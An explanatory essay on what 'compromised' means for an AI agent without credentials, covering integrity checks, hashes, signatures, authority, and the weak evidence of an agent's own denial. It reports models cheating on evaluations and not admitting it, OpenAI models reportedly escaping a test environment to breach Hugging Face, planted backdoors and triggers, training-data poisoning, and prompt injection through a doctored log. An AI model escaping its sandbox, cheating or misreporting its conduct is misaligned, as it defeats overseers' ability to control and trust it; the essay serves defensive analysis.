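# Whether an AI agent without credentials can be shown to be uncompromised, and what "compromised" means for it

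## The parts of an AI agent and how software is checked for tampering

An AI agent is a language model and the software that lets it read inputs, use tools and take actions. Businesses and public bodies use agents to write code, sort email and answer customers' questions, often with nobody watching each step. Outsiders can tamper with an agent, like any other software, so people who rely on one have reason to ask whether someone has tampered with it.

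Whether a person's online account is compromised usually depends on its credential, a secret such as a password, key or token whose possession counts as proof of identity or permission. If the password leaks, people call the account compromised and the owner changes the password. An agent may have no password to leak, but somebody can still alter its model, rewrite its instructions or slip misleading text into what it reads, and a new password would fix none of this. To show that such an agent is intact, someone has to check the agent itself, which has several parts.

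### What an agent consists of

NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency, defines an agent as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that gives the model tools. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. The software around the model, usually called the harness, is ordinary code: the loop that runs the model, plus its tools, settings and permissions. The model only produces text. When that text is a request to use a tool, the harness runs the tool and returns the result to the model.

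The model's context is all the text it is reading at a given moment. It normally begins with a system prompt, which gives the operator's standing instructions for every conversation. The conversation follows, along with any documents or tool results that the harness has fetched. Many agents also have persistent memory, which consists of notes that the agent stores and reads again in later sessions, so information from one session can enter the context of another.

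Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, puts the dependence on all these parts into one expression. The probability that the system produces an output or action $a$ is

$$p_\theta(a \mid x, e, m, h)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x$ for the current conversational input, $e$ for surroundings such as tool descriptions and retrieved documents, $m$ for persistent memory or configuration, and $h$ for the state and policy of the harness. A change to any of the five can change what the agent does. Someone who inspects only the weights has therefore pinned down one quantity out of five, which is why Matsuoka treats the whole "model-agent system" as the thing to analyse. A model that behaves well in a plain chat window may behave differently inside another harness.

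Suppose a public library puts a help-desk agent on its website, and a hosting company runs the model and the harness on its own computers. When a visitor types a question, the harness combines the system prompt, the agent's notes and the question into a context. The model then outputs either an answer or a request to search the library's catalogue. If it requests a search, the harness runs it, adds the results to the context and runs the model again. The agent sometimes writes notes for later use, such as that the Elm Street branch closes early on Fridays. The catalogue is open to everyone and the notes are stored on the same machine, so the agent holds no password, key or token. One afternoon a visitor asks it, "Have you been hacked?"

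Different parties control the agent's parts, which change at very different speeds. The last column below follows Matsuoka's account of how to reset each part, and the other columns describe the library's arrangement.

| Part | Who normally changes it | How often | How to undo a bad change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer that trained the model, or anyone who retrains a copy | Every few months, or never | Replace the file with a known-good one |
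| Harness and tools | The hosting company's programmers | With each software update | Uninstall and rebuild |
| System prompt | Library staff | When opening hours or policies change | Restore a protected copy |
| Persistent memory | The agent, in the course of conversations | Many times a day | Rebuild from records of known origin |
| Context | Visitors, and whoever wrote the text that a search returns | With every message | Clear it |

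Some things don't fit into any one row. A downloaded model comes with small companion files, including a template that arranges a conversation into the form the model expects. Matsuoka points out that editing such a file can change what the model reads without changing any weights. The number of copies also matters. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes the trained model, which stays the same until someone retrains it, from the configured agent, which may last only for a session or a task, and from the individual process running on a particular machine. Thousands of processes can run one configuration at once, so an engineer may inspect one copy of the library agent and find it in order while the visitor is talking to a different copy.

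### Three meanings of "without credentials"

People use the phrase "agent without credentials" for very different situations. In the mildest, the agent has no login of its own. The company runs it on an API key (a secret string that a program sends to a service to gain access) shared by several programs, so the agent has a secret, but the key doesn't identify which program is calling. This is common. Otsuka and colleagues report that only 21.9% of organizations treat agents as having their own independent identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys and others let them inherit logins made for human staff.

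An agent can also act on a borrowed login. If the library let visitors sign in and ask the agent to renew their loans, the visitor's account would issue a token, and the agent could do whatever that token allowed while the grant lasted. Otsuka and colleagues add that each further handover, say to a second agent, should narrow the permitted actions. An agent like this has no account of its own, but a thief who took it over could still act on the visitor's account.

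Finally, an agent may hold no secrets, like the library agent, which leaves nothing for a thief to steal or for the library to revoke. This is an extreme case and, judging by the figures above, not typical of business agents. It arguably falls outside NIST's request, which concerns agents that can make persistent changes outside themselves, because the library agent writes only to its own notes. But it is the useful case here because questions about passwords don't apply to it.

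Such an agent can still do harm. Matsuoka considers a chat-only model with no tools, credentials, network access or lasting memory, and concludes that it could not delete anything by itself but could still produce "manipulated text" or lead a user to disclose something. The library agent could tell a visitor that her card has expired and send her to a fake page to re-enter her number and PIN, exposing her credentials even though the agent has none of its own.

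Its notes make matters somewhat worse than in Matsuoka's case. A false note about fines misleads everyone who asks about fines until somebody removes it. The notes could also leak secrets. According to Matsuoka, a leak through a corrupted agent requires access to a secret, a trigger for the bad behaviour, the authority to act, a way out for the data and someone to receive it. Visitors supply the secrets when they ask for books about divorce or a diagnosis. If all visitors share one set of notes, the data can leak through the chat box to the next person who uses it.

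### What the word "intact" covers

*Data Integrity* (Cawthra, Ekstrom and colleagues, 2020), written for NIST, defines three properties that security engineers try to protect. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can see the information, so nobody else reads a visitor's question about divorce. Integrity means that nobody has improperly modified or destroyed the information, so the system prompt is still the one the library wrote. Availability means that people can get the information reliably and on time, so the help desk answers when someone asks.

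The visitor's question is mostly about integrity. NIST's glossary entry for *integrity* collects more than twenty definitions from official documents. A few count any alteration as a loss of integrity, but most count only improper or unauthorized alteration. Only the second reading is workable for an agent, since an agent that writes notes is constantly altering itself. Under that reading, a checker who finds a change still has to find out whether whoever made it had permission.

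An intact agent can still be unsafe. Separately from attacks and planted flaws, NIST's request for information lists the risk that "uncompromised models" could threaten confidentiality, availability or integrity by pursuing the wrong objective.

### Hashes and signatures

The tools for checking integrity are much older than AI agents. NIST asked for advice on securing agents, and *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports that respondents broadly agreed that established cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting.

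A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, one of the functions in NIST's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012), pads the file, cuts it into 512-bit blocks and mixes each block in order into a running value. The final value is the hash. It is always 256 bits long, usually written as 64 letters and digits, whether the file is a one-line system prompt or a hundred gigabytes of weights. Any change to the file will almost certainly change the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash as a given file.

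The length matters a good deal. Kim and Spafford (1993), in *The Design and Implementation of Tripwire*, described an early program for watching the files on Unix computers, and tested how easily an intruder could doctor a file and keep its fingerprint. Against a fingerprint of $n$ bits, trial and error takes about $2^{n-1}$ attempts on average. On an ordinary workstation of the time, forging a match for the computer's login program took 0.42 seconds with one 16-bit checksum and four hours with a 32-bit one. With a 128-bit function, 130 workstations searched for several weeks and found nothing. At 256 bits the expected number of attempts is $2^{255}$, or roughly $6 \times 10^{76}$. (Length doesn't help if the function is easy to run backwards, as simple checksums are.)

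A hash does not show who approved the file. An attacker who replaces the weights on a download page can also replace the hash printed beside them. A digital signature links the file to its signer. Under NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the signer makes a pair of keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. To sign a file, the signer computes its hash and combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone can then recompute the hash and use the public key to check the signature against it. If the check succeeds, the holder of the private key signed this file and nobody has altered it since.

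An agent with no credentials can still have signed weights, because the signing key belongs to the publisher. According to the standard, the whole scheme depends on the publisher keeping that key secret. A signature also isn't evidence that the model is good, since a publisher can just as easily sign a bad one.

In late 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reported that new research from the AI company Anthropic weakens the mathematics behind two government standards, including ML-DSA, a signature method meant to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic described no practical break, and US security agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography in use. NIST (2026) assessed the results and remains confident in its standards, while urging organizations to adopt them faster. For someone checking an agent today, the signature algorithm is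 probably the smallest concern, because a thief who copies the publisher's private key can forge signatures without breaking the algorithm.

### A check needs something to compare with

Kim and Spafford's Tripwire shows the basic procedure. While the computer is in good order, the program computes a fingerprint for each important file and saves the list. Later it computes the fingerprints again and reports any that differ. Each saved fingerprint is a reference value, meaning the approved hash, or more generally the approved behaviour, that a checker compares the system with. Nobody can tell that a file is unaltered from its current contents alone, because that requires a record of what it was before.

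An intruder who can edit the list of fingerprints can defeat the check, so Kim and Spafford recommended keeping the list on read-only media. The list also has to be made on a clean system. Linux Journal's *Intrusion Detection for the Masses* calls an integrity checker with an untrustworthy database "worthless". If the hosting company downloads a doctored model and records its hash, every later check will pass as long as the doctored model stays the same.

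The checker needs protection too. Kim and Spafford wanted theirs to run without help from other programs on the machine, because an intruder could have tampered with those programs. The same problem arises in remote attestation, in which a distant machine sends evidence of what it is running to a verifier. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, published by the internet's main standards body, the IETF, requires the party that relies on the result to trust the verifier that judged the evidence. That party can demand that the verifier first prove its own condition, but then it must judge that proof, and the process ends at some key or device that somebody decided in advance to trust.

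Comparing hashes works well for the library agent's weights, since they should stay identical for months and one hash covers them. The harness and the system prompt are nearly as easy to check, provided someone updates the reference value after each approved edit. Memory is much harder. Kim and Spafford complained that most files on a computer are supposed to change, and that a tool that reports every change makes the important changes hard to find. The agent's notes are all supposed to change, and nobody has an approved version of what they should contain at a given moment. The context is new with every message, so there is no earlier state to compare it with.

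A checker might compare the agent's answers instead. It would need more than one saved answer as a reference, because Otsuka and colleagues note that the same weights can give different outputs to the same input. The IETF design allows comparisons other than strict equality, so a reference value could be a range or a statistical pattern over many answers. The checker then has to decide how much deviation to tolerate, which it doesn't have to do when comparing exact hashes of files.

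How much can be checked also depends on who is checking. The hosting company can hash every file on its machines, but a host that is dishonest or controlled by intruders can report false hashes. The library can keep its own copy of the system prompt, but it learns about the weights only from the host. The visitor who typed the question has only a chat box, and so has no access to the files and no reference values to compare them with.

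## What "compromised" can mean when there is no password

The visitor who asked the library's agent whether anyone had hacked it was probably thinking of a stolen password. Security engineers use "compromised" more broadly, and not very consistently. NIST's glossary of security terms lists nine definitions of *compromise* from official documents. Four define it as the unauthorized disclosure, modification or use of sensitive data, with cryptographic keys as the example. Another covers only the disclosure of classified data to people without permission to see it. The library agent has no keys and no classified data, so these five definitions hardly apply to it, even if someone tampers with its weights or its notes.

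The remaining four definitions are broader. One adds the unauthorized modification of a "security-related system, device or process", provided the purpose was to gain unauthorized access. Two describe a violation of a system's security policy in which something is disclosed, modified, destroyed or lost without authorization, and both cover "intentional or unintentional" events. Under those two, a librarian who breaks the library's editing rules and pastes the wrong draft into the system prompt has unintentionally compromised the agent. The last defines "compromise" as a verb meaning to reduce the trust associated with a key, system, device or process.

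One of the policy-violation definitions also sets a standard of evidence, calling compromise "a judgment, based on the preponderance of the evidence". This is the usual test in American civil courts and means more likely than not, so an investigator can call an agent compromised on evidence well short of proof. The other definition requires even less evidence, since it applies when a loss or modification "may have occurred".

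Failing to meet either standard for compromise doesn't show that an agent is uncompromised. If the evidence makes tampering 40% likely, the agent doesn't count as compromised under the preponderance test, but it hasn't been shown to be intact. Anyone relying on the agent needs the probability of tampering to be low, and how low depends on the job. One chance in ten might be tolerable for a help desk agent that gives out opening hours, but it would be far too high for one that moves money.

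NIST's *system integrity* entry is closer to what the visitor wants to know. A system has this quality when it "performs its intended function in an unimpaired manner" and is free from unauthorized manipulation, "whether intentional or accidental". These are separate conditions, because a system can malfunction without any manipulation or be manipulated and still seem to work perfectly.

### Four candidate definitions

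For an agent, "compromised" could mean at least four things. The everyday meaning is that a secret has leaked. It is reasonable to ask whether this has happened to an agent that runs on a company's API key, but the question concerns the key more than the agent, because a thief can copy the key without altering the agent.

Compromise could instead mean that some part of the agent differs from its approved version, which can be tested by comparing hashes. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on threats to government AI, starts from a similar idea. It defines AI integrity as freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications" that could compromise a system's outputs or behaviour, and applies this to the weights, the training data, and the infrastructure for training and running the model. The word "secret" extends the definition to a hidden loyalty planted by the developer,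 which would arguably be authorized because a developer has authority over its own model.

Another definition of compromise depends on the agent's task rather than its parts. Li (2026), in *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior*, considers agents on supercomputers shared by many research groups. Li calls an agent hijacked when something it reads leads it beyond the job it was given, even though neither the user's permissions nor the agent's own settings forbid any single step. Suppose a researcher who belongs to projects A and B asks an agent to find out why a job in project A failed, and a doctored log leads the agent to read project B's files. The computer records a member of project B reading project B's files, which is allowed. Nobody stole a password or bypassed a permission, but the agent exceeded the authority implied by its debugging task.

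Someone still has to say what a task implies, and that can be difficult. Li leaves open how users should specify a task's scope when the legitimate work is exploratory. The library has the same difficulty with an instruction like "help visitors", which doesn't settle whether an agent that recommends a bookshop has left its task. Li's position paper is useful here for its definition, but it doesn't measure how often hijacking happens.

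Finally, "compromised" could mean that the system serves someone else's ends. Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on integrity into sabotage, which makes a model less capable, and subversion, which makes the model itself advance the attacker's interests. The least sophisticated form of subversion is a systematic political bias, which they expect ordinary evaluations to find. A backdoor, in which a trigger phrase sets off malicious behaviour, is more sophisticated. The most sophisticated is a secret loyalty, in which the model schemes for the attacker across many situations without needing a trigger. They judged that the models of the time lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency that secret loyalties require, but might soon acquire them.

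This definition is probably the closest to what people fear. It is also the hardest to check, because a file doesn't record who benefits from it.

### Where a compromise can sit

A changed part or a hidden loyalty has to be located somewhere. Matsuoka lists six places where someone can introduce dormant behaviour into an agent. In the table below, the first and last columns follow that list, and the middle column applies it to the library.

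| Where it sits | What it might be in the library agent | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, or an add-on that modifies them | A model that somebody retrained on poisoned examples | It travels with the file and may survive further training |
| Stored context, such as memory and searchable documents | A false note about fines | As long as anyone keeps the store |
| Harness settings and extensions | A doctored description of the catalogue tool | Through restarts, depending on the harness |
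| Companion files that the software interprets | An edited conversation template | It travels with a model file that looks valid |
| Passing input | A malicious sentence in a catalogue record | Until the context clears, unless the agent copies it elsewhere |
| Executable code | A malicious program in the model's installer | Like other malware, whether or not the model ever runs |

Matsuoka describes the dormant condition by splitting the agent's behaviour in two, malicious and benign. With $z$ as shorthand for everything outside the weights that affects the agent (its input, surroundings, memory and harness), the split is

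$$p_\theta(a \mid z)=\begin{cases}p_{\text{mal}}(a \mid z) & \text{if } T(z)=1\\ p_{\text{benign}}(a \mid z) & \text{if } T(z)=0\end{cases}$$

where $T$ is the trigger, which equals 1 when the situation satisfies a hidden condition and 0 otherwise. The condition can be a phrase, but it can also be a date, a particular tool, or something that builds up over several turns of conversation. While $T=0$ the agent behaves normally, so an afternoon of sensible answers is weak evidence that it has no implant.

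In Matsuoka's terms, an implant is latent if it changes the agent's future behavior but stays inactive under ordinary observation. It is durable if it survives when someone clears the current context. A malicious sentence that the library agent reads in a catalogue record isn't durable at first, but it becomes durable if the agent summarizes it into its notes. The agent may then act on it weeks later for a different visitor.

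Matsuoka asks people who report an implant to always state its location, because the same bad action can start in any of the six places, and each place needs a different repair.

### Seven cases

The candidate definitions conflict when applied to particular events, even though they sound compatible. Seven kinds of event are enough to show the differences. The first is an authorized update, which no sensible definition should count as a compromise.

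A second kind is undisclosed compression. A company that serves someone else's model can round its weights to fewer bits, which makes the model cheaper to run but changes some of its answers. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), a paper on checking whether a provider ran a model as promised, cites an evaluation of companies serving the open model Kimi K2. Some vendors reached only 61–72% similarity to a reference implementation on coarse statistics about how the model called tools. These figures show how much services offering the same model can differ, but they don't establish that anyone compressed it, since a bug or a wrong setting could have the same effect.

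On May 14, 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X, began answering questions about baseball, video games and streaming services with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces xAI's explanation that someone made "an unauthorized modification" to the Grok response bot's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI said the change violated its internal policies and circumvented its review process for prompt changes. An Associated Press report in Newsday (2025) adds that an employee made the change. It also reports that Grok received instructions in February to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump, and that an xAI co-founder said an employee had made that change without asking anyone.

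xAI didn't name the employee or explain in any detail what had changed, so the word "unauthorized" rests on the company's own account. Outsiders could still tell that something had happened. The computer scientist Jen Golbeck sent Grok a photograph from a dog show, asked whether it was true, and got an answer about white genocide. She inferred that someone had hard-coded the response, because chatbot answers normally vary and these kept making nearly identical points.

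The fourth case involved no attacker. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how bugs in the systems that run its Claude models degraded answers in August and early September 2025. The first bug, which began on August 5, initially sent 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine change to how the company distributed traffic increased that share on August 29, and it reached 16% in the worst hour on August 31. Another bug occasionally gave a high probability to text that made no sense in context, so a few people who asked questions in English may have seen Thai in the answer. The third, which involved a fault in the compiler that translates code for the chips, could exclude the model's most likely next word from consideration. Anthropic's engineers had deployed all of these changes in the normal course of work.

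The fifth case is an unaltered model steered by a malicious document, as with Li's doctored log. The sixth is a backdoor present at release, and Banerjee and Aarne report a real example. A security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text into public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and users could then get around the finished model's safety guardrails.

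The last case is a model that misbehaves with no attacker behind it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, and its chief executive later said he believed there was "no malicious intent" by OpenAI, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

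The table shows whether each event compromised the agent itself, leaving aside any other system the agent harmed. The last column applies Banerjee and Aarne's wording.

| Case | A secret has leaked | A part differs from its approved version | It acts outside its task's authority | It serves someone else's ends | Secret or unauthorized modification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorized update | No | No, once someone updates the reference value | No | No | No |
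| Quietly compressed model | No | Disputed: the developer's file and the provider's differ | No | Disputed: it saves the provider money | Probably, because it is secret |
| Grok edit, May 2025 | No | Yes | Disputed | Probably | Yes |
| Anthropic serving bugs | No | No for the weights; disputed for the serving code | No | No | No |
| Malicious document | Only if the agent passes one on | No | Yes | Yes | No |
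| Backdoor at release | No | No | Not until triggered | Yes | Yes |
| Misbehaviour with no attacker | No | No | Yes | No | No |

The leaked-secret definition misses nearly everything, as one would expect for an agent that has no secrets.

Comparing an agent with its approved version catches the Grok edit but misses the backdoor. DeepSeek published the file it meant to publish, so a downloaded copy would match the official hash. The comparison also misses the malicious document, because the weights, harness and system prompt all match the approved version. These misses are serious because backdoors and malicious documents are two of the main ways to attack an agent.

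The task-based definition covers the document but fits Grok's case less well. An agent learns much of its task from the system prompt, which the employee had changed, so on one reading Grok was doing its assigned job when it brought up South Africa. The user, who had asked about baseball, would disagree. Li's wording excludes the case because an edit to the system prompt isn't content that the agent comes across while working. This kind of test also can't detect a dormant backdoor, which by design hasn't yet made the agent do anything wrong.

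If "compromised" depends on whose ends the system serves, the document and the backdoor both count. The Grok edit probably does too, but nobody outside xAI knows why the employee made it. A model that breaks into another company's computers while trying to pass a test isn't serving an outsider, so it counts as uncompromised under this definition, and an operator who heard it described that way might be seriously misled.

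### Whether a compromise needs an adversary

The serving bugs and the misbehaving model both raise the question of whether anything can be compromised if nobody attacked it. NIST's definitions differ on whether an attacker is needed. One definition of integrity in its glossary measures "an attacker's ability to manipulate or remove data", while a definition of data integrity covers accidental changes and losses. Some of the glossary's definitions of *security incident* include anything that jeopardizes confidentiality, integrity or availability. Those that follow US federal statute add "without lawful authority", and one from an engineering standard includes any "anomalous or unexpected event". *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive calling the Hugging Face breach a "significant security incident". Given these definitions,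 he could say so without implying that anyone had attacked OpenAI.

The best reason to define "compromised" as requiring an adversary is that a break-in calls for a very different response from a bug. An intruder, unlike a bug, can hide or come back by another route after someone fixes the problem. Anthropic could reverse its faulty changes and watch the symptoms stop. A company that finds an intruder's edit has to check what else the intruder touched, and finding the system prompt clean one day is little evidence that the agent's notes are clean. The definition is also fairer to a firm that admits to a bug, which shouldn't sound as if it were confessing to a break-in.

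But the user gets the same bad answer either way, and the company may be unable to tell for some time which it is dealing with. Anthropic says that the first complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. Its evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. A saboteur who wanted to make Claude slightly and intermittently worse could have caused much the same symptoms. Banerjee and Aarne consider sabotage relatively easy to detect with performance monitoring and benchmarks. Anthropic's experience suggests that this is true of large, steady losses of ability but much less so of small, intermittent ones.

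Most technical checks don't distinguish between motives. Karvonen and colleagues set theirs up as a choice between two hypotheses: either the provider followed an agreed specification and any differences are harmless numerical noise, or the provider deviated from it in some way. Deviations caused by a spy, a cost-cutting manager or a compiler bug would all fall under the second.

It seems better to define "compromised" without reference to an adversary and to treat the cause as a separate finding. A claim that an agent is uncompromised does have to consider adversaries, because a test that reliably finds random faults may be useless against someone who knows the test and has built the alteration to pass it. The strength of the claim therefore depends on how capable an attacker the check could have caught.

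The word "compromised" still fits poorly for a model that misbehaves on its own. With a bug there is an intended behaviour to restore, and with an attack there is usually an earlier clean state. But if training produced a model that pursues the wrong objective, the approved version already has the problem, so reinstalling it changes nothing. NIST's phrase "uncompromised models" for such systems is reasonable, as long as readers don't take it to mean "safe". Such a model can also attack another model. Banerjee and Aarne list misaligned AI agents among the threat actors who might tamper with a model, alongside nation-states, insiders and terrorist organizations.

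### Who decides what is authorized

Nearly every definition so far contains the word "unauthorized", but several parties could authorize a change to an agent. If xAI's reviewers had approved the May edit, the prompt and the replies to users would have been the same, but the modification would have been authorized. The investor Paul Graham worried about this possibility at the time. According to Newsday, he wrote that it would do real harm if the people who control popular AI systems slipped in their own opinions "on the fly".

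A case closer to that arrangement followed in July 2025, when Grok posted replies with Nazi references. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the team, which this time blamed an update to its own code for causing the system "to deviate from its intended behavior". While praising Hitler's party, the bot could have passed a check against the company's latest approved code but would have failed one against the behaviour the company intended.

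After the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts, which gave the public a reference to compare the bot with. xAI was posting the prompts by hand, and the programmer Simon Willison noticed that the published history lacked a line the company blamed for the July replies. An outsider who relied on the public copy would have been using an incomplete record, which is a more ordinary problem than a forged one.

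Developers and operators can also disagree. The US Department of War (the Pentagon) used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model, under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It demanded that Anthropic permit all lawful uses. When Anthropic refused to drop the two restrictions, the government designated the company a supply chain risk. In the lawsuit that followed, the government argued that it could not trust Anthropic "to ensure the integrity of its models".

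The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found mostly for Anthropic. Nobody disputed that Anthropic had no access to its technology once it was running in a national security system and no technical means of enforcing its usage terms. The judge saw no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model. A month later, a federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result in a parallel case under a different statute. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* page quotes the appeals court's conclusion that the Secretary "did not transgress any limits on his authority".

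The government worried about what a supplier might do later. The district court found no evidence that the supplier had tampered with anything, so there was no basis for calling the model compromised under the changed-part definition. Read literally, though, NIST's wording would let us say that the dispute itself compromised the model by reducing the government's trust in it. That reading is too loose to be useful, but the concern behind it has some merit. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, sides with the operator and argues that the decision gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor reserves control over lawful military uses. An operator can reasonably decline to depend on a supplier it distrusts, but it shouldn't describe that choice as a finding about the model.

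The same court record describes a smaller, more typical episode. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. For a health agency, a model that won't answer questions about disease is impaired. Anthropic had built in those refusals for the general public. Nothing in the record suggested malice, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. Until then, the model was arguably performing its "intended function" for Anthropic but not for the CDC, even though its weights were the same for both.

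Some researchers treat the user as the authority. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) defines "instruction integrity" as the condition that every action traces back to an instruction from an authenticated user and not to injected content. The user can delegate, so if someone tells an agent to follow a recipe on a web page, the recipe's steps count as authorized within that scope. By this definition, instructions in Li's doctored log are unauthorized, because the researcher asked the agent to read the log, not to obey it. *What Guides the Agent?* (2026) similarly assumes, for its analysis, that users are trusted, that outside sources of content are not, and that the agent is "honest but vulnerable", meaning that it will not deliberately break the rules but may mistake malicious content for an instruction.

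Neither scheme fits the library without adjustment. Its visitors don't sign in, so strictly speaking the agent has no authenticated users, and none of its actions could pass the test of instruction integrity. The library also can't trust every visitor, since any of them might plant a false note for the next one. It would have to divide the authority. Perhaps the developer approves the weights, the library approves the system prompt and the rules for notes, and a visitor can authorize only what happens in her own conversation. Other operators will divide it differently, but someone has to settle the division before a check begins.

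### A form of the question that a check can answer

"Is it compromised?" leaves out too much to have an answer. A usable version names the part, the reference, the authority that approved the reference, and the period. These can go into one condition. Let $s_i(t)$ be the state of part $i$ at time $t$, and let $R_i^A(t)$ be the set of states that authority $A$ approves for that part at that time. Part $i$ is intact for $A$ from $t_0$ to $t_1$ if

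$$s_i(t) \in R_i^A(t) \quad \text{for every } t \text{ in } [t_0, t_1],$$

and compromised for $A$ if the condition fails at any moment in between. The "state" can be a file or a pattern of behaviour, depending on what the reference describes.

This resolves several disputed entries in the table. An authorized update changes the approved set along with the part, so it is not a compromise. The provider's approved set includes the compressed model, but the developer's may not, and a customer can ask which of the two the contract promised. Karvonen and colleagues show that such a promise has to specify the weights, the numerical precision, the settings for choosing each word, and the seed for the random numbers. From about 3:15 a.m. on May 14 until xAI corrected it, Grok's system prompt departed from what the company's review process had approved. The backdoor is still a hard case, but the reason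 is clearer. Its weights are in the set of files the developer approved but outside the set of models without hidden triggers, and nobody can write that second set down as a list of hashes.

The period matters because most checks look at single moments. Anthropic's routing bug affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. If each test request had an independent chance of landing on a wrong server, a checker would have needed about 373 requests for a 95% chance of hitting at least one, since $0.992^{373}$ is roughly 0.05. In the worst hour, 18 would have been enough. But Anthropic's routing tended to keep a user on the same server, so one tester could have sent hundreds of requests and seen nothing wrong while nearly all of another tester's requests were affected. A tester who hit an affected request would still have had to recognize it.

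*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives a hypothetical case in which this kind of precision is useful. A trading agent's model, tools, credentials and settings are all unchanged, but a monitor detects that material from less trusted sources is increasingly influencing what the agent does. The system records that the integrity of the context has degraded as of that time, without classifying the model as "confused" or "poisoned". The agent then loses its permission to trade on its own, but it may still analyse securities and propose orders of up to $1,000, which need separate authorization before they are executed. If the system had recorded only that the agent was "compromised", the operator would have had no basis for letting it keep those tasks.

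The library could likewise tell its visitor that, according to the hosting company, the weights matched the developer's published hash at nine this morning, that the system prompt matches the copy the head librarian approved on Monday, and that nobody has reviewed the agent's notes since Friday.

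## Why neither the agent's own word nor a valid login settles the question

But the visitor asked the agent, not the library's staff. Suppose it answers, "No, I haven't been hacked." An intact agent would probably say this, but so would an altered one if whoever altered it took any care. One extra line in the system prompt may be enough to produce that reply.

### What a "no" is worth

Bayes' rule gives the value of the answer. The odds that the agent is intact, after the visitor hears "no", are

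$$\frac{P(\text{intact} \mid \text{no})}{P(\text{compromised} \mid \text{no})} = \frac{P(\text{intact})}{P(\text{compromised})} \times L, \qquad L = \frac{P(\text{no} \mid \text{intact})}{P(\text{no} \mid \text{compromised})}$$

where $L$ is the likelihood ratio. If both kinds of agent say "no" equally often, $L$ is 1 and the visitor has learned nothing.

Suppose the chance of compromise was 10% before she asked, so the odds were 9 to 1 that the agent was intact. The table shows the calculation for four cases. The 45% and 80% figures are only illustrative, because they come from experiments, described below, on other kinds of trouble.

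| Assumed behaviour | Intact agent says "no" | Compromised agent says "no" | $L$ | Chance of compromise after a "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A compromised agent admits it slightly more than half the time | 100% | 45% | 2.2 | 4.8% |
| A compromised agent notices a fifth of the time | 100% | 80% | 1.25 | 8.2% |
| The alteration is well made | 100% | 100% | 1 | 10% |
| The alteration is well made, and an intact agent often replies that it can't tell | 70% | 100% | 0.7 | 13.7% |

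"I can't tell" is a more accurate answer than "no" for most agents asked whether they are compromised. If a developer has trained an agent to answer that way, a flat "no" is slight evidence that the agent has been compromised.

Asking fifty times doesn't help much. With a well-made alteration, $L$ stays at 1 however often she asks. In the other cases she can't multiply the ratios, because the same weights and system prompt produce all fifty answers.

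When an agent is asked whether it is compromised, a "yes" can be much stronger evidence than a "no", provided that intact agents rarely say "yes". An operator who gets a "yes" should investigate, but a "no" doesn't show that the agent is uncompromised.

### Whether models admit what they did

An agent should find it easier to answer whether it broke a rule than whether someone tampered with it, because its own actions are often still in its context. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports how models did on this easier question. Each model had to hack a simulated computer system, within set limits, to find a hidden string of letters and numbers. Another language model read the record of each run and flagged any attempt to go outside those limits, such as searching the internet for the solution or attacking the machine that ran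 the test.

All five models tried to cheat in some runs. The rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs), according to the Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). When AISI asked the models whether they had done anything suspicious or prohibited, they did not consistently admit it, and they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. Some of these answers may have been honest mistakes, since models often described a prohibited action as allowed. The models' written reasoning wasn't a reliable check either, because it often didn't mention the cheating.

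These results are from July 2026. In December, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covered a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. But a model that cheats less often isn't necessarily more candid when it does cheat.

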